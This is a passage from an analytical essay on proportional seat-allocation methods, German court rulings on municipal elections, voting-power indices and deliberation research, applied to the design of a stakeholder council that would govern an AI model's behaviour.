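| D | 1.75 | 2 | 0.875 | 2 |
| E | 1.00 | no remainder | none | 1 |
| F | 0.65 | 1 | 0.650 | 0 |
| G | 0.55 | 1 | 0.550 | 0 |
| H | 0.30 | 1 | 0.300 | 0 |

The four leftover seats go to B, C, A and D. The council is the same as under D'Hondt or with a first divisor of 1.4.

A wins a leftover seat with a fraction of only 0.25 because its ten whole seats count again in the second step. A group with ten whole seats scores at least 10/11, or 0.909, however small its fraction. A group without a whole seat scores only its fraction, so a claim of 10.01 beats a claim of 0.90. The FDP, a liberal party that sued over the method, called this an electoral version of the Matthew principle, after the biblical line about giving more to those who already have.

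E illustrates another problem that the FDP raised. The law did not cover claims without a remainder. Read literally, it would give E a score of 1.00/1, the highest of all, and therefore a second seat at D's expense. With one more person, E's claim would rise to about 1.02, its score would fall to 0.51, and it would lose the second seat. The parliament answered that a party without a remainder obviously takes no part in the second step, and the table uses that reading.

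### Four judges against three

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether to add up the effects across municipalities. The FDP calculated that the Rock method would have cost it 136 seats across the state in 2020 and given 476 more to the three largest parties, whose parliamentary groups had introduced it. It also cited a Bavarian ruling from 1992 against a method whose advantage for large parties added up over seven separate allocations. The parliament called such totals irrelevant, arguing that voters have a right to equality in their own municipality and that a seat won with too few votes in one town doesn't become fair because a similar party was unlucky elsewhere. It added that the new rule was easier to understand and that different parties are large in different places.

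On 20 May 2025 the court decided for the FDP by four votes to three. The majority held that detecting a systematic advantage requires comparing many elections. It relied on reports by mathematicians. In simulations by Behnke and Oelbermann, the bias toward the larger party was about six times as great under Rock as under Sainte-Laguë. Pukelsheim had shown that a party with a claim of 19.1 could take a leftover seat from one with a claim of 1.9, since 19.1/20 is slightly more than 1.9/2. The court rejected the objection that large parties differ from town to town. In 2020 only the larger parties that backed the law would have gained seats, and every small party would have lost some.

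The majority then applied the 2008 test and found nothing abnormal in Sainte-Laguë. The parliament had listed cases where rounding helped a party and left out the equally likely cases where it hurt one. Making votes more equal could in principle be a compelling reason, but the new method made them less equal. It also hurt parties with claims to more than one seat, which went beyond its stated purpose. Being easier to understand was not a sufficient reason. The parliament had not argued that the councils were in danger of failing.

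The three dissenting judges thought the majority had applied the wrong standard. In their view, equality is each voter's individual right in a particular election, and averages over hundreds of councils can't measure it. They rejected the majority's finding that the law lacked a sufficient factual basis, because nobody had disputed the 41 cases. They accepted that the Rock method disadvantages small parties in other ways, but thought this was no more serious than the advantage Sainte-Laguë had given those parties. They held that both methods produce some unavoidable inequality and that parliament may choose between them.

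### Hesse's return to D'Hondt

In 1980, Hesse replaced D'Hondt with the largest remainder method for municipal elections. The CDU and SPD brought D'Hondt back in 2025, and the FDP sued there as well.

The Staatsgerichtshof des Landes Hessen declared the change void on 28 January 2026, less than two months before the next municipal elections. Mathematical experts for both sides had agreed that D'Hondt regularly favours large parties and that largest remainder, on average, favours neither large nor small ones. The court held that a parliament must choose the most neutral method possible and may not return to one that distorts the result more than the method in use.

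The Hessian court ruled out changing the method even if a council's work was under real threat, a possibility that the court in North Rhine-Westphalia had left open. It held that a method for allocating seats has the purely technical task of translating votes into seats, and that a legislature may not use it to reduce fragmentation. If councils have trouble working, legislators can change the councils' operating rules. The FDP had suggested rules on agendas, the minimum size of party groups and the make-up of committees. The court added that the government had produced no solid evidence of trouble.

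One judge, Richter, dissented. He accepted that D'Hondt is less exact and favours large parties, but noted that the state of Saarland uses it for its parliament and many EU countries use it for European elections. The Federal Constitutional Court has consistently accepted it, and so had the Hessian court until this ruling, which he saw as a break with that case law. He argued that legislators could choose among constitutional methods and that, if they needed a reason, their experience with fragmented councils was enough. He also pointed out that the ruling revived largest remainder, which specialists consider outdated too.

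Verfassungsblog's *Hessischer Eigensinn* (2026) similarly criticizes the decision for departing from the Federal Constitutional Court's line, and warns that it might hurt the small parties it seems to help. That could happen if legislators turned to an explicit threshold, which the decision doesn't rule out. The Hessian court denied any conflict, since it was interpreting Hesse's constitution, not the federal one, and the federal decisions concerned the Bundestag. The federal judges had also never considered returning to a less proportional method for the sake of its distortions.

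### What D'Hondt would have done in 422 municipalities

*Kein Zurück zu D'Hondt* (Pukelsheim, 2026) recalculated Hesse's 2021 municipal elections under all three methods. The article grew out of a report that the FDP commissioned for the Hessian case, but it uses official results, so anyone can repeat the calculations. In those elections, 2,005 lists of candidates competed for 12,526 seats in 422 municipalities.

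Switching from largest remainder to D'Hondt would have moved 272 seats, all from weaker lists to stronger ones. Switching to Sainte-Laguë would have moved only 46, 22 to stronger lists and 24 to weaker ones. The CDU and SPD, which passed the law, would have gained 94 and 68 seats under D'Hondt, and the FDP would have lost 52. The Greens, a large party in the state as a whole, would have lost seven, which supports the point that parties aren't equally strong everywhere.

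Pukelsheim's formula for the bias of D'Hondt gives an idea of what to expect. With *n* groups, the *k*-th largest gets on average

½ (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n − 1)

seats more than its claim, and a negative result means a loss. With eight groups, the largest gains 0.86 of a seat and the smallest loses 0.44. Only the top three gain anything. The formula requires at least twice as many seats as groups, a condition that the example council meets.

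D'Hondt would also have increased the number of members sitting alone for their party, which Hesse's government had wanted it to reduce.

| Seats won by a list | Largest remainder | Sainte-Laguë | D'Hondt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 36 | 92 |
| One | 155 | 150 | 169 |
| Two | 198 | 203 | 166 |
| Three or more | 1,617 | 1,616 | 1,578 |

D'Hondt would have left 57 more of the smallest lists without a seat. But it also takes seats from slightly larger lists, and at least 71 of those would have dropped from two seats to one. The number of lone members would therefore have risen by 14. Of the three methods, Sainte-Laguë would have produced the fewest lone members.

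The town of Rodgau, with 45 seats, shows how this happens. Its three smallest lists had claims of 1.81, 1.70 and 1.60 seats. Largest remainder gives the first two lists two seats each, so only the third has a lone member. D'Hondt rounds all three down, leaving each with a lone member, and the two freed seats go to the town's largest lists, the CDU and the Greens.

The opposite can happen in big cities with many tiny lists. In Frankfurt, according to the court, D'Hondt would have removed five one-seat lists and cut two others from two seats to one. Overall, there would have been three fewer lone members. The Greens would have gone from 23 seats to 25 and the CDU from 20 to 23.

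Unlike D'Hondt, raising the first divisor leaves the later rounding points unchanged, so it removes lone members without directly making it harder for a group to win a second seat. If a council only wants fewer lone members, a first divisor of 1.4 is therefore better than D'Hondt, though the freed seats still tend to go to larger groups.

### Explicit thresholds

If the minimum share is stated openly, people can at least see who is excluded and why. German courts have nevertheless been strict about such thresholds in local elections. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2008) held that a 5 percent threshold can be justified only if it is reasonably probable that local councils' ability to function would otherwise be impaired. Legislators have sometimes responded by setting a lower threshold. Berlin introduced one of 3 percent for its district assemblies after the city's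 constitutional court struck down the 5 percent threshold in 1997, according to a 2008 Bundestag research paper.

Pukelsheim considers the government's worry about councils' work legitimate but rejects its remedy. He suggests a threshold of 1 or 1.5 percent, which would matter only in large councils because the number of seats already keeps tiny lists out of small ones. With the list numbers found in Hesse, a 1.5 percent threshold would start to exclude lists under Sainte-Laguë at about 37 seats, and a 1 percent threshold at about 59. He wants a lone member in a large city to represent more than a vanishingly small group of voters.

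A 1.5 percent threshold is more moderate than a return to D'Hondt, but it could be harsh in big cities. In the largest council in his data, which has 93 seats, a 1.5 percent share is a claim to 1.4 seats, so the threshold would exclude some lists entitled to more than a whole seat. Even the full-claim rule of 2007 was not meant to do that. A 1 percent threshold would exclude claims of up to 0.93 seats there.

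Neither a 1 percent nor a 1.5 percent threshold would change anything in the example council of 25. In a council of 100 with the same eight groups, H would have a claim to 1.2 seats, so it would pass the 1 percent threshold but fail the 1.5 percent one.

Thresholds also exclude groups regardless of how they behave. In a debate over the 5 percent threshold for the parliament of Saxony-Anhalt, Milad Schubart argued for abolishing it, partly because parties willing to compromise might narrowly fail while obstructive ones were far above 5 percent. Otte (2026), in *Wahlrecht als der falsche Hebel*, replies that electoral law must not distinguish between parties by their politics or their readiness to compromise, and that the threshold exists precisely for situations where the number of small parties is growing. Otte is right that a rule about size should ignore content, but this means organisers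 can't expect such a rule to remove the groups that make agreement difficult.

### Would these reasons hold for a council on AI?

No court has considered a council that decides how an AI model behaves, so this is analysis, not law. Such a council does not have to keep a government in office, but it must agree on the wording of rules, often by a deadline.

Over-representation is the reason that applies best here. The dissenting judges of 2025 rightly say that averages over hundreds of elections don't help a voter in one of them, and there would be only one council. G would have 1.82 times its share in every term, with no under-represented group of the same size elsewhere to balance this. But judging a single council by itself supports, at most, giving G's seat to B, as a first divisor of 1.2 would. It doesn't justify also giving F's seat to A.

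Excluding F and G would shorten meetings less than it might seem, because the council would still have 25 members who may want to speak. The two seats would go to A and B instead. Having five groups instead of seven would save some time if each group makes an opening statement. Limits on speaking time would save more, and would apply to everyone.

Excluding one-seat groups also doesn't prevent a small group from holding the deciding votes. Suppose A disagrees with B and C about a rule. Under the pure method, A has ten seats and so do B and C together. Either side needs three of the remaining five votes, and no single group can supply them. With a first divisor of 1.4, A has 11 seats, B and C together have 11, D has two and E has one. D, with 7 percent of the people, can now give either side its majority of 13. If D sided with A, the two would outvote everyone else although they represent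 only 48 percent of the people.

The argument about weak support hardly applies to stakeholder groups. A party with 1 percent of the vote has failed to persuade the other 99 percent, but a group of people with a rare disability isn't small because it failed to persuade anyone, and it can't grow by campaigning. A small share can also be a large number of people. If a council represents a hundred million people, a group with 1 percent has a million members.

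A serious reply in defense of exclusion is that a larger council may not finish in time. Each additional group brings its own priorities and, if the council decides by consensus, may be able to block a rule. A city council that runs out of time will meet again next month, and the town's existing rules stay in force until then. A council on AI may get only a few weekends to comment on a model that the company wants to release. If it doesn't finish, the company's own draft probably takes effect, and every group loses its say, including the small ones. On this view, G is better off with a council of five groups that finishes than with a council of seven that doesn't.

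This could be true, and the German cases can't disprove it for a kind of council that has hardly been tried. But it holds only if F and G cause the delay. A single member who blocks a consensus could equally come from A, and the remedy for that is to allow a vote when talks fail. The company is also partly responsible for the missed deadline, because it sets the timetable. Organisers could require it to wait, or let the council's last agreed text stand until there is a new one.

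The standard that German courts apply to local councils would serve an AI council well, even without legal force. Organisers would start without a hurdle and record how long decisions take and what delays them. They would add a hurdle only if the record showed that the number of small groups was slowing decisions and that changes to procedure hadn't solved this.

They should also keep the decision away from those who would gain from it. The Hessian court was wary of parliamentary majorities that write electoral rules to their own advantage, and the 162 extra seats for the CDU and SPD in Pukelsheim's figures show why. In the example council, A and B hold 16 of the 25 seats under the pure method, so they could adopt a first divisor of 1.4 on their own and take the seats of F and G at the start of the next term. To prevent this, the founding rules could fix the divisor and let only an independent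 body change it.

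## What a single seat is worth in votes and in discussion

Raising the first divisor to 1.4 takes one seat each from F and G and gives them to A and B. How much F and G lose depends on what a seat is for. A seat gives its holder one vote out of 25 and a chance to answer other members' arguments and raise problems that nobody else has noticed. A member can have either benefit without the other, for example by speaking at every meeting but never changing a result.

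### How often one vote decides

The usual measure of power to decide is the Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965. To calculate it, we list every coalition (combination of members who might vote for a proposal) and count how often a given member turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. The member's index is this count divided by the total of all members' counts.

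Suppose the example council needs 13 of its 25 votes to pass a rule, and each group votes as a bloc. Under pure Sainte-Laguë seven groups have seats, so the six groups other than G can split for and against in 64 ways. G has one vote, so it decides only if the others in favour have exactly 12 votes. That happens in four cases:

- A and D (10 + 2)
- A, E and F (10 + 1 + 1)
- B, C and D (6 + 4 + 2)
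- B, C, E and F (6 + 4 + 1 + 1)

Group A decides the outcome whenever the other groups in favour have 3 to 12 votes, which happens in 48 of the 64 cases. With a first divisor of 1.4, only five groups have seats, so there are 16 cases for each group.

| Group | Share of people | Seats, pure method | Decides, out of 64 | Index | Seats, divisor 1.4 | Decides, out of 16 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
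| A | 41.0% | 10 | 48 | 46% | 11 | 12 | 50% |
| B | 27.0% | 6 | 16 | 15% | 7 | 4 | 17% |
| C | 15.0% | 4 | 16 | 15% | 4 | 4 | 17% |
| D | 7.0% | 2 | 12 | 12% | 2 | 4 | 17% |
| E | 4.0% | 1 | 4 | 4% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| F | 2.6% | 1 | 4 | 4% | 0 | – | 0% |
| G | 2.2% | 1 | 4 | 4% | 0 | – | 0% |

Under the pure method, B's six seats give it no more voting power than C's four. The two extra seats would change the result only if the other groups in favour had seven or eight votes in total, and no combination of those groups adds up to either number.

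With a first divisor of 1.4, E's seat never decides a vote as long as the groups vote as blocs. It would do so only if the other groups in favour had exactly 12 votes, and blocs of 11, 7, 4 and 2 can't add up to 12. Voting theorists call such a member a dummy. E has no voting power even though its representation ratio is exactly 1.

A and B gain nothing from the seats they take, either. Under both methods, A decides in three quarters of the cases and B in a quarter. A's index rises only because the other groups' counts fall. Only D decides more often, up from 19 percent of cases to 25 percent, although it has two seats under both methods.

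The small groups also have much more power when they vote together. If E, F and G always voted the same way under the pure method, their three votes would decide the result in a quarter of the cases, as often as B's six. D would then become the dummy. A first divisor of 1.4 rules out this alliance because E is the only one of the three that still gets a seat.

### Two-thirds majorities and free votes

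Requiring a two-thirds majority, 17 votes, does little for the small groups. Under the pure method, the groups other than A have only 15 seats together, so nothing can pass without A. The indices become 45 percent for A, 26 for B, 10 for C, 8 for D and a little over 3 each for E, F and G. G decides in three cases instead of four. With a first divisor of 1.4, E still never decides. The higher threshold mainly gives the largest group a veto, which matters if the developer's own draft takes effect whenever the council fails to agree.

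Letting members vote freely instead of as blocs changes far more. If all 25 members vote independently and are as likely to vote for a rule as against it, each member decides the outcome when the other 24 split evenly, which happens about 16 percent of the time. A group's share of power then equals its share of seats. G's member decides the outcome more than twice as often as under bloc voting, and E's seat has the same power as any other even with a first divisor of 1.4.

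But this works only if the large groups' members also vote independently. If A's ten members vote as a bloc while the other 15 vote independently, A is decisive in more than 99 percent of votes and G's member in about 0.6 percent. A small group could therefore gain more from a ban on instructing members how to vote, or from a secret ballot that makes instructions hard to enforce, than from a second seat.

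All these figures treat every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true of real groups. If A and D always vote on opposite sides, two of the four cases in which G decides will never occur. Ellenberg (2026), in *Why winning seats may not make a new party politically decisive*, uses simulations of Israel's parliament, where a government needs 61 of 120 seats, to show how much a new party's influence depends on support for the other parties. He added the same new party, with the same assumed appeal to outside voters, to four sets of polling figures. The chance that its bloc would reach 61 seats was 5 percent in one set, 15 percent in another and 49 percent in a third. In the fourth it was 100 percent, but the bloc already had a majority without the new party. The index is therefore most useful for comparing rules before anyone knows how the groups will vote.

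### Being present and being present in proportion

Even in the best of these cases, G's vote rarely changes the outcome. The stronger argument for giving G a seat is that its member could contribute to the discussion.

Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, separates two tasks of a representative body. One is to settle conflicts of interest by voting, where she thinks each interest should have votes in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The other is to work out through discussion which policies are good and for whom. For that task, every group with relevant information or a relevant perspective should ideally have at least one person who can speak for it. Left-handed people, for instance, should take part in a discussion about the design of surgical instruments, however few they are.

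A first divisor of 1.4 makes discussion worse because it removes the only person who can speak for F and adds an eleventh member to A, who will probably have little to say that the other ten haven't. It also makes voting less proportional, since F and G have a joint claim to 1.2 seats, and two seats are closer to that than none.

Mansbridge also argues that voting and discussion need different kinds of representative. A right-handed politician can vote for left-handers' interests if left-handers would otherwise punish the politician at the next election. But discussion takes unpredictable turns, which gives an advantage to people who have lived with the problem. She thinks this matters most when a group distrusts outsiders or its members haven't yet worked out what they want (their interests are "uncrystallized"). Many people probably haven't worked out how they want an AI model to treat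 them. And if members of an AI council don't face re-election, A's members can ignore F without being punished.

Mansbridge gives four reasons why a disadvantaged group may need its full proportional number of members for discussion, even though one is enough in theory. Several members can develop ideas together that go against the prevailing view. They may need a critical mass before they dare to voice an unpopular position, or before others believe that the group holds it. They can also spread out across the committees where much of the work happens. Most important to her, they can show that the group's members disagree with each other. She argues that Congress represented Black Americans better with both William Gray and George Crockett than it would have with only one of them. Gray chaired the House Budget Committee and did not back the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget,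 while Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing a visa to Yasir Arafat.

These reasons favour large groups and medium-sized ones like D, which can have several seats. They don't help G, whose proportional share is about half a seat. Mansbridge notes an exception, taken from the philosopher Will Kymlicka, that fits G and H better. If a useful perspective would get no seat under proportionality, the body can give it a minimum presence anyway.

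### Who can speak for a group

Giving a group a single member also encourages people to assume that everyone in the group shares one essential nature and that nobody else can understand them. Mansbridge considers this the greatest cost of choosing representatives by group. If F were deaf people, its one member might use sign language and regard deafness as a culture, while others in F had lost their hearing late in life and mainly wanted good captions. The council would hear only the first view and could easily assume that everyone in F held it.

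A representative who shares a group's identity won't necessarily act for that group, either. Mansbridge cites a study of New Hampshire's legislature in the 1970s, when it had the highest percentage of women in the country. Most of those women did not see themselves as acting for women. She also quotes the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who observed that we can't tell what representatives do from their similarity to constituents.

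But it would be odd to leave out a group because no member can speak for all of it, since nobody holds A to that standard. *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes*, which introduces essays on Mansbridge's article, describes the same problem for women in politics. Scholars worry about treating women as all alike, but arguing against women's presence seems to support having more men.

Mansbridge would justify a group's place by its history instead of its nature. She suggests asking whether the group has fewer representatives than chance would produce, whether its members think they can represent themselves, and whether dominant groups have ever deliberately kept them out. The first question draws on the political theorist Anne Phillips, who treats a group's unexplained absence as a sign that something is silencing it. Special treatment is no longer justified once the barriers are gone. This test would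 support some small groups much more strongly than others of the same size, which divisor methods can't do because they allocate seats by size alone.

In *Discursive Representation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) propose representing discourses instead of groups. A discourse, as they define it, is a shared way of making sense of an issue, with its own assumptions about what exists, who can act and what motivates them. Phillips contrasts a "politics of presence", which is representation by social identity, with a "politics of ideas", and Dryzek and Niemeyer place their proposal in the second category. They doubt that people of different ages, incomes and ethnicities will reliably bring different discourses. They also think a discourse can have force independent of social structure, whereas Young assumed that people in similar social positions have similar perspectives.

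They want every relevant line of criticism to be present, rather than seats for discourses in proportion to their followers. They argue that proportionality can even do harm, because discussion tends to push a group further in the direction most of its members already lean, so the other side needs a solid presence from the beginning. They also cite an experiment which found that a message's weight in a forum depends more on how often people hear it than on how many people say it. A lone member who keeps raising the same point may therefore have more influence than their share of the seats.

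Their "Chamber of Discourses" could have 15 to 20 citizens. To choose them, researchers would ask perhaps several hundred people to sort 35 to 60 statements about an issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". A statistical procedure called factor analysis would then reduce the answers to a few typical patterns, the discourses, and show how closely each person matches each one. An earlier study of Russian politics found three discourses this way. The person closest to "chastened democracy" was a public relations manager, and the two closest to "authoritarian development" were a student and a construction worker.

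For an AI council, this would avoid the rounding problem and the need to count each group's members. But it gives much of the power to whoever writes the statements and runs the analysis, a danger that Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge. They also warn that ordinary opinion surveys miss marginal discourses that their designers didn't think of. F could lose both its seat and the chance to speak from experience, because if its members mostly share a discourse with part of B, the best match might be someone from B who has never needed captions.

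### One voice among many

Some experiments test whether a lone member gets heard. The most useful one, reported in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), varied both the number of women in a group and the rule for making decisions. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, each containing zero to five women. Each group discussed how to redistribute money that its members would earn in a later task, then voted by secret ballot. About half the groups decided by majority, and the rest had to be unanimous. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track and measured everyone's share of the talking time, where an equal share would be 20 percent.

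| Women in the group | Average woman's share of talk, majority rule | Average woman's share of talk, unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for about a third less than an equal share of the time, and women reached an equal share only when there were four of them. Under unanimity, even a lone woman came close to an equal share. Karpowitz and colleagues explain this by the norms each rule creates. If everyone has to agree, every vote can decide the result, so the group has reason to listen to everyone. This suggests that voting power and the chance to be heard are connected. If the other members know that E's vote can't change the result, they have less reason to listen to E.

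Participants who talked more also received more votes when asked after the discussion to name the most influential person in their group. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when women were few and the group decided by majority rule, women faced a negative balance of interruptions while speaking. Both they and others then saw them as less influential.

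However, unanimity isn't a simple remedy. It also helped lone men, who took 29 percent of the talking time among four women, compared with 18 percent under majority rule. In a council of 25, it would let any member, including each of A's ten, block a rule. A two-thirds rule makes G's vote decisive less often, so it doesn't offer a milder version of the same benefit.

The experiment also differs quite a bit from G's situation. Women are half the population, and a lone woman made up a fifth of her group, while G has one seat in 25. All the participants were white and non-Hispanic, and only nine or ten groups under each rule had a lone woman. Still, the findings make it hard to assume that a group with a seat will automatically be heard.

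Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried to help lone dissenters with a language model. They formed 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who held a different opinion. In one condition, the model regularly posted its own counterarguments in the group chat. In another, the junior could also send it private messages, which it rewrote and posted as its own, so nobody could tell where an objection came from.

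The private channel made the juniors participate more, but they felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied. Without the private channel, the model's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and satisfaction. Anonymity may therefore be a poor substitute for being able to dissent openly. Anonymity would also be hard to achieve on a council of stakeholder groups, since everyone would know who usually raises F's concerns.

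### Minority views in a text written by AI

A council on AI may well use a language model to draft its texts, so it matters how such drafts treat minorities. The best-known test used the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model now several generations old. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the test, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

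The participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many group statements. Another predicted how each person would rank them, and the system picked a winner in a simulated election in which everyone's ranking counted equally. The participants then ranked the best drafts and critiqued the winner, and the system used their critiques to produce revised statements. In a separate comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time.

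To measure how much weight each side received, Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into numerical vectors and placed them on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average. Its weight was proportional in the initial statements, at 0.29, and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because the initial statement already pleased the majority and the minority wrote the critiques that changed it. Participants preferred the revised versions about two thirds of the time, so the majority apparently didn't object to the changes.

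The minority had more influence on the text than its numbers would suggest, but people's own opinions moved toward the majority's position overall. Across the three main sets of groups, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

This evidence is encouraging for a group like G but indirect, because even a lone dissenter in a group of five is 20 percent of the participants. The measure also captures only how far a statement leans toward yes or no. If G asked for a sentence about screen readers and nobody opposed it, the measure could miss both the request and the fact that the statement left it out.

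Later work has found problems at larger scales. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they considered their view a minority one. Several language models then summarised the opinions, and all of them represented the self-described minority views less well than other views. These summaries had no round of critiques, the step that raised the minority's weight in the Habermas Machine.

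*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas never said that discussion should aim at consensus. The paper adds that approval of a text isn't enough, and that participants should be able to trace and contest how the text represents them. In reply to a similar worry, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can describe a disagreement instead of hiding it. If so, a council could let the minority write its own part of the statement.

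### When nobody from the group is there

H gets no seat under any of these rules, but a language model could in principle speak for it. Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this in *The Empty Chair*, at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about the environment. In a one-hour session, a model used their small-group discussions to generate characters whose views were missing, such as the owner of a local small business, and objections they might raise.

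The delegates agreed strongly that the tool had sparked discussion of missing perspectives, and some groups added questions about costs for small businesses to their list for an expert panel. The delegates found the model's own questions less useful because they were often too general. One delegate feared that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for bringing in real people. There was no control group, so a human facilitator who asked "who is missing?" might have done as well.

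The delegate's worry is especially serious for very small groups. Fulay and Roy note that language models tend to predict minority opinions less accurately and can caricature them. A model might give the council a plausible but wrong idea of what H's twelve people want, and nobody in the room could correct it.

Letting real people send an AI agent in their place should reduce this risk, but the early evidence is mixed. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents write opinions and rank proposals for absent users, who can correct them later. Opinions that agents wrote from general knowledge of their users were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649), though the comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase.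 If agents make their users sound alike, the people with the most unusual views lose the most, and H would do better to answer questions itself on each topic.

### Losing a vote and still feeling heard

G will usually be unable to change the result, so it also matters whether its members accept decisions that go against them. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 181 Americans who voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI beforehand about their lives and views. Some explored a chart of other participants where they could read and listen to the experiences behind different opinions. Others did both or neither. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

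People who saw the chart trusted the decision more, by 0.71 of a standard deviation, and better understood how it was made. Their own views on the proposals did not measurably change. People who had been interviewed felt more heard, by 0.51 of a standard deviation, but the chart raised their trust much less. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people may have felt more invested, and so reacted worse when they lost.

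This is useful for a council that will often disappoint its small groups, and it would take little effort to let losing members hear the reasons and experiences behind the other side's votes. Organisers should also be cautious, because the interview made people feel more heard even though the researchers had fixed every outcome in advance. A developer could get the same result from a council whose advice it ignored. To find out whether G's seat has any effect, organisers would have to compare the drafts from before and after G's member spoke, because a satisfaction survey might look equally good either way.

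## Other ways to give small groups a voice

On the example council, the pure Sainte-Laguë method gives seats to F and G, but H's twelve people would get one only if the council had at least 42 seats. Organisers who want to hear from H on a smaller council can guarantee it a seat, give it a chance to win one by lot, or count votes in fractions. They can also share out something other than seats, such as a model's individual decisions or space in the text of its rules.

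### A seat for every group

The simplest remedy is to give every group one seat before dividing up the rest. The US Constitution does this for the states in the House of Representatives, and since 1941 the House has used Huntington-Hill, a divisor method that builds in the guarantee. Each seat goes to the state with the highest quotient, which is its population divided by √(s(s + 1)), where *s* is the number of seats it already has. For a state with no seats, the divisor is zero and the quotient is infinite, so every state gets a first seat before any state gets a second. The next divisors are 1.41, 2.45 and 3.46. The corresponding Sainte-Laguë divisors, halved to put them on the same scale, are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the two methods are nearly the same after the first seat.

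| Rule (25 seats) | Seats for A to H |
|---|---|
| Pure Sainte-Laguë | 10, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Sainte-Laguë with one seat guaranteed | 10, 6, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Huntington-Hill | 9, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Adams' method | 9, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| D'Hondt with one seat guaranteed | 10, 7, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Giving H a seat means taking one from another group, and which group loses it depends on the method. If the council otherwise keeps to Sainte-Laguë, C loses its fourth seat, because that was the last one awarded. Under Huntington-Hill, A narrowly loses its tenth seat instead, because its quotient for that seat is 43.22 and C's quotient for a fourth is 43.30. A then has nine seats for a claim of 10.25, which breaks the quota rule.

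In *Probability of Quota Violations in Divisor Apportionment Methods with Nonzero Allocations*, Wunder and Cutrone (2026) calculated how often guaranteeing every state a seat violates quota when there are three states and the smallest is tiny. As the number of seats grows, the probability approaches 39 percent for Adams' method and 19 percent for both Huntington-Hill and Sainte-Laguë with a guaranteed seat. In each violation, the largest state gets too few seats. The probability for D'Hondt with a guaranteed seat approaches zero, because D'Hondt strongly favors large states. On the example council, this method takes the small groups' seats from C and D. These probabilities assume that all ratios between the states' sizes are equally likely, and nobody has calculated them for eight groups.

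Adams' method gives the same council as Huntington-Hill here, but it favors small groups more on larger councils. It gives E a second seat on a council of 29, when E's claim is only 1.16 seats. Under Huntington-Hill, E doesn't get a second seat until the council has 38.

With eight groups, guaranteeing every group a seat has little effect on A, whose representation ratio falls from 0.98 to 0.88 under Huntington-Hill. With the thirty scattered minorities, however, a council of 25 couldn't seat every group. On a council of 35, the minorities would hold 30 seats with 30 percent of the people, leaving five seats for the group with 70 percent.

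A guaranteed seat for every group also gives groups a much stronger reason to split, since a piece of any size would win a seat. Under the pure method, B could get at most ten seats by dividing itself. With a guarantee, it could register as 18 groups of 15 people each. There would then be 25 groups for 25 seats, so B would hold 18 and A's 410 people would have one. The guarantee works in the House because states can't split at will. It would work in a council only if somebody independent controlled the list of groups.

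### More than one seat

Some bodies go further and favour smaller groups over larger ones at every size. *Fair Representation in the European Parliament* (Balinski and Young, 1982) describes how ten countries shared 434 seats at the time. Luxembourg had six seats, about ten times its proportional share of 0.58, while West Germany had 81, though its proportional share was nearly 100. Each West German member represented about 759,000 people, and each Greek member about 382,000. The EU now calls this principle degressive proportionality, meaning that a larger country gets more seats but each of its members represents more people.

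The seat numbers came from bargaining. Denmark's negotiators had instructions not to accept fewer than 16 seats. Belgium had 25 and preferred an even number, so it gave Denmark one.

A council could instead use a formula, such as applying Sainte-Laguë to the square roots of the groups' sizes. In the example council, this would give A to H 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 seats. A and B, with 68 percent of the people, would have 11 of the 25 seats and could no longer pass a rule on their own.

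Balinski and Young thought that such an arrangement suited countries that vote as blocs, and would become harder to defend as members formed parties across borders. They compared it with the compromise of 1787, in which large American states made concessions to persuade small ones to join. A council on AI has no such reason to make concessions, because F's 26 people can't refuse to join. The best reason for favouring them is that somebody on the council should speak for them, and one seat is enough for that.

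Balinski and Young also suggest a fair way to make room for a minimum. Members below the minimum are raised to it, and everyone else's claim shrinks by the same percentage until the total fits. With one seat each for E to H, groups A to D would share 21 seats instead of 22.5, so each claim would fall by 6.7 percent, to 9.57, 6.30, 3.50 and 1.63. Rounding these claims by Sainte-Laguë produces the council in the second row of the table. C loses the whole seat only because its reduced claim is exactly at the rounding point.

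### Leaving it to chance

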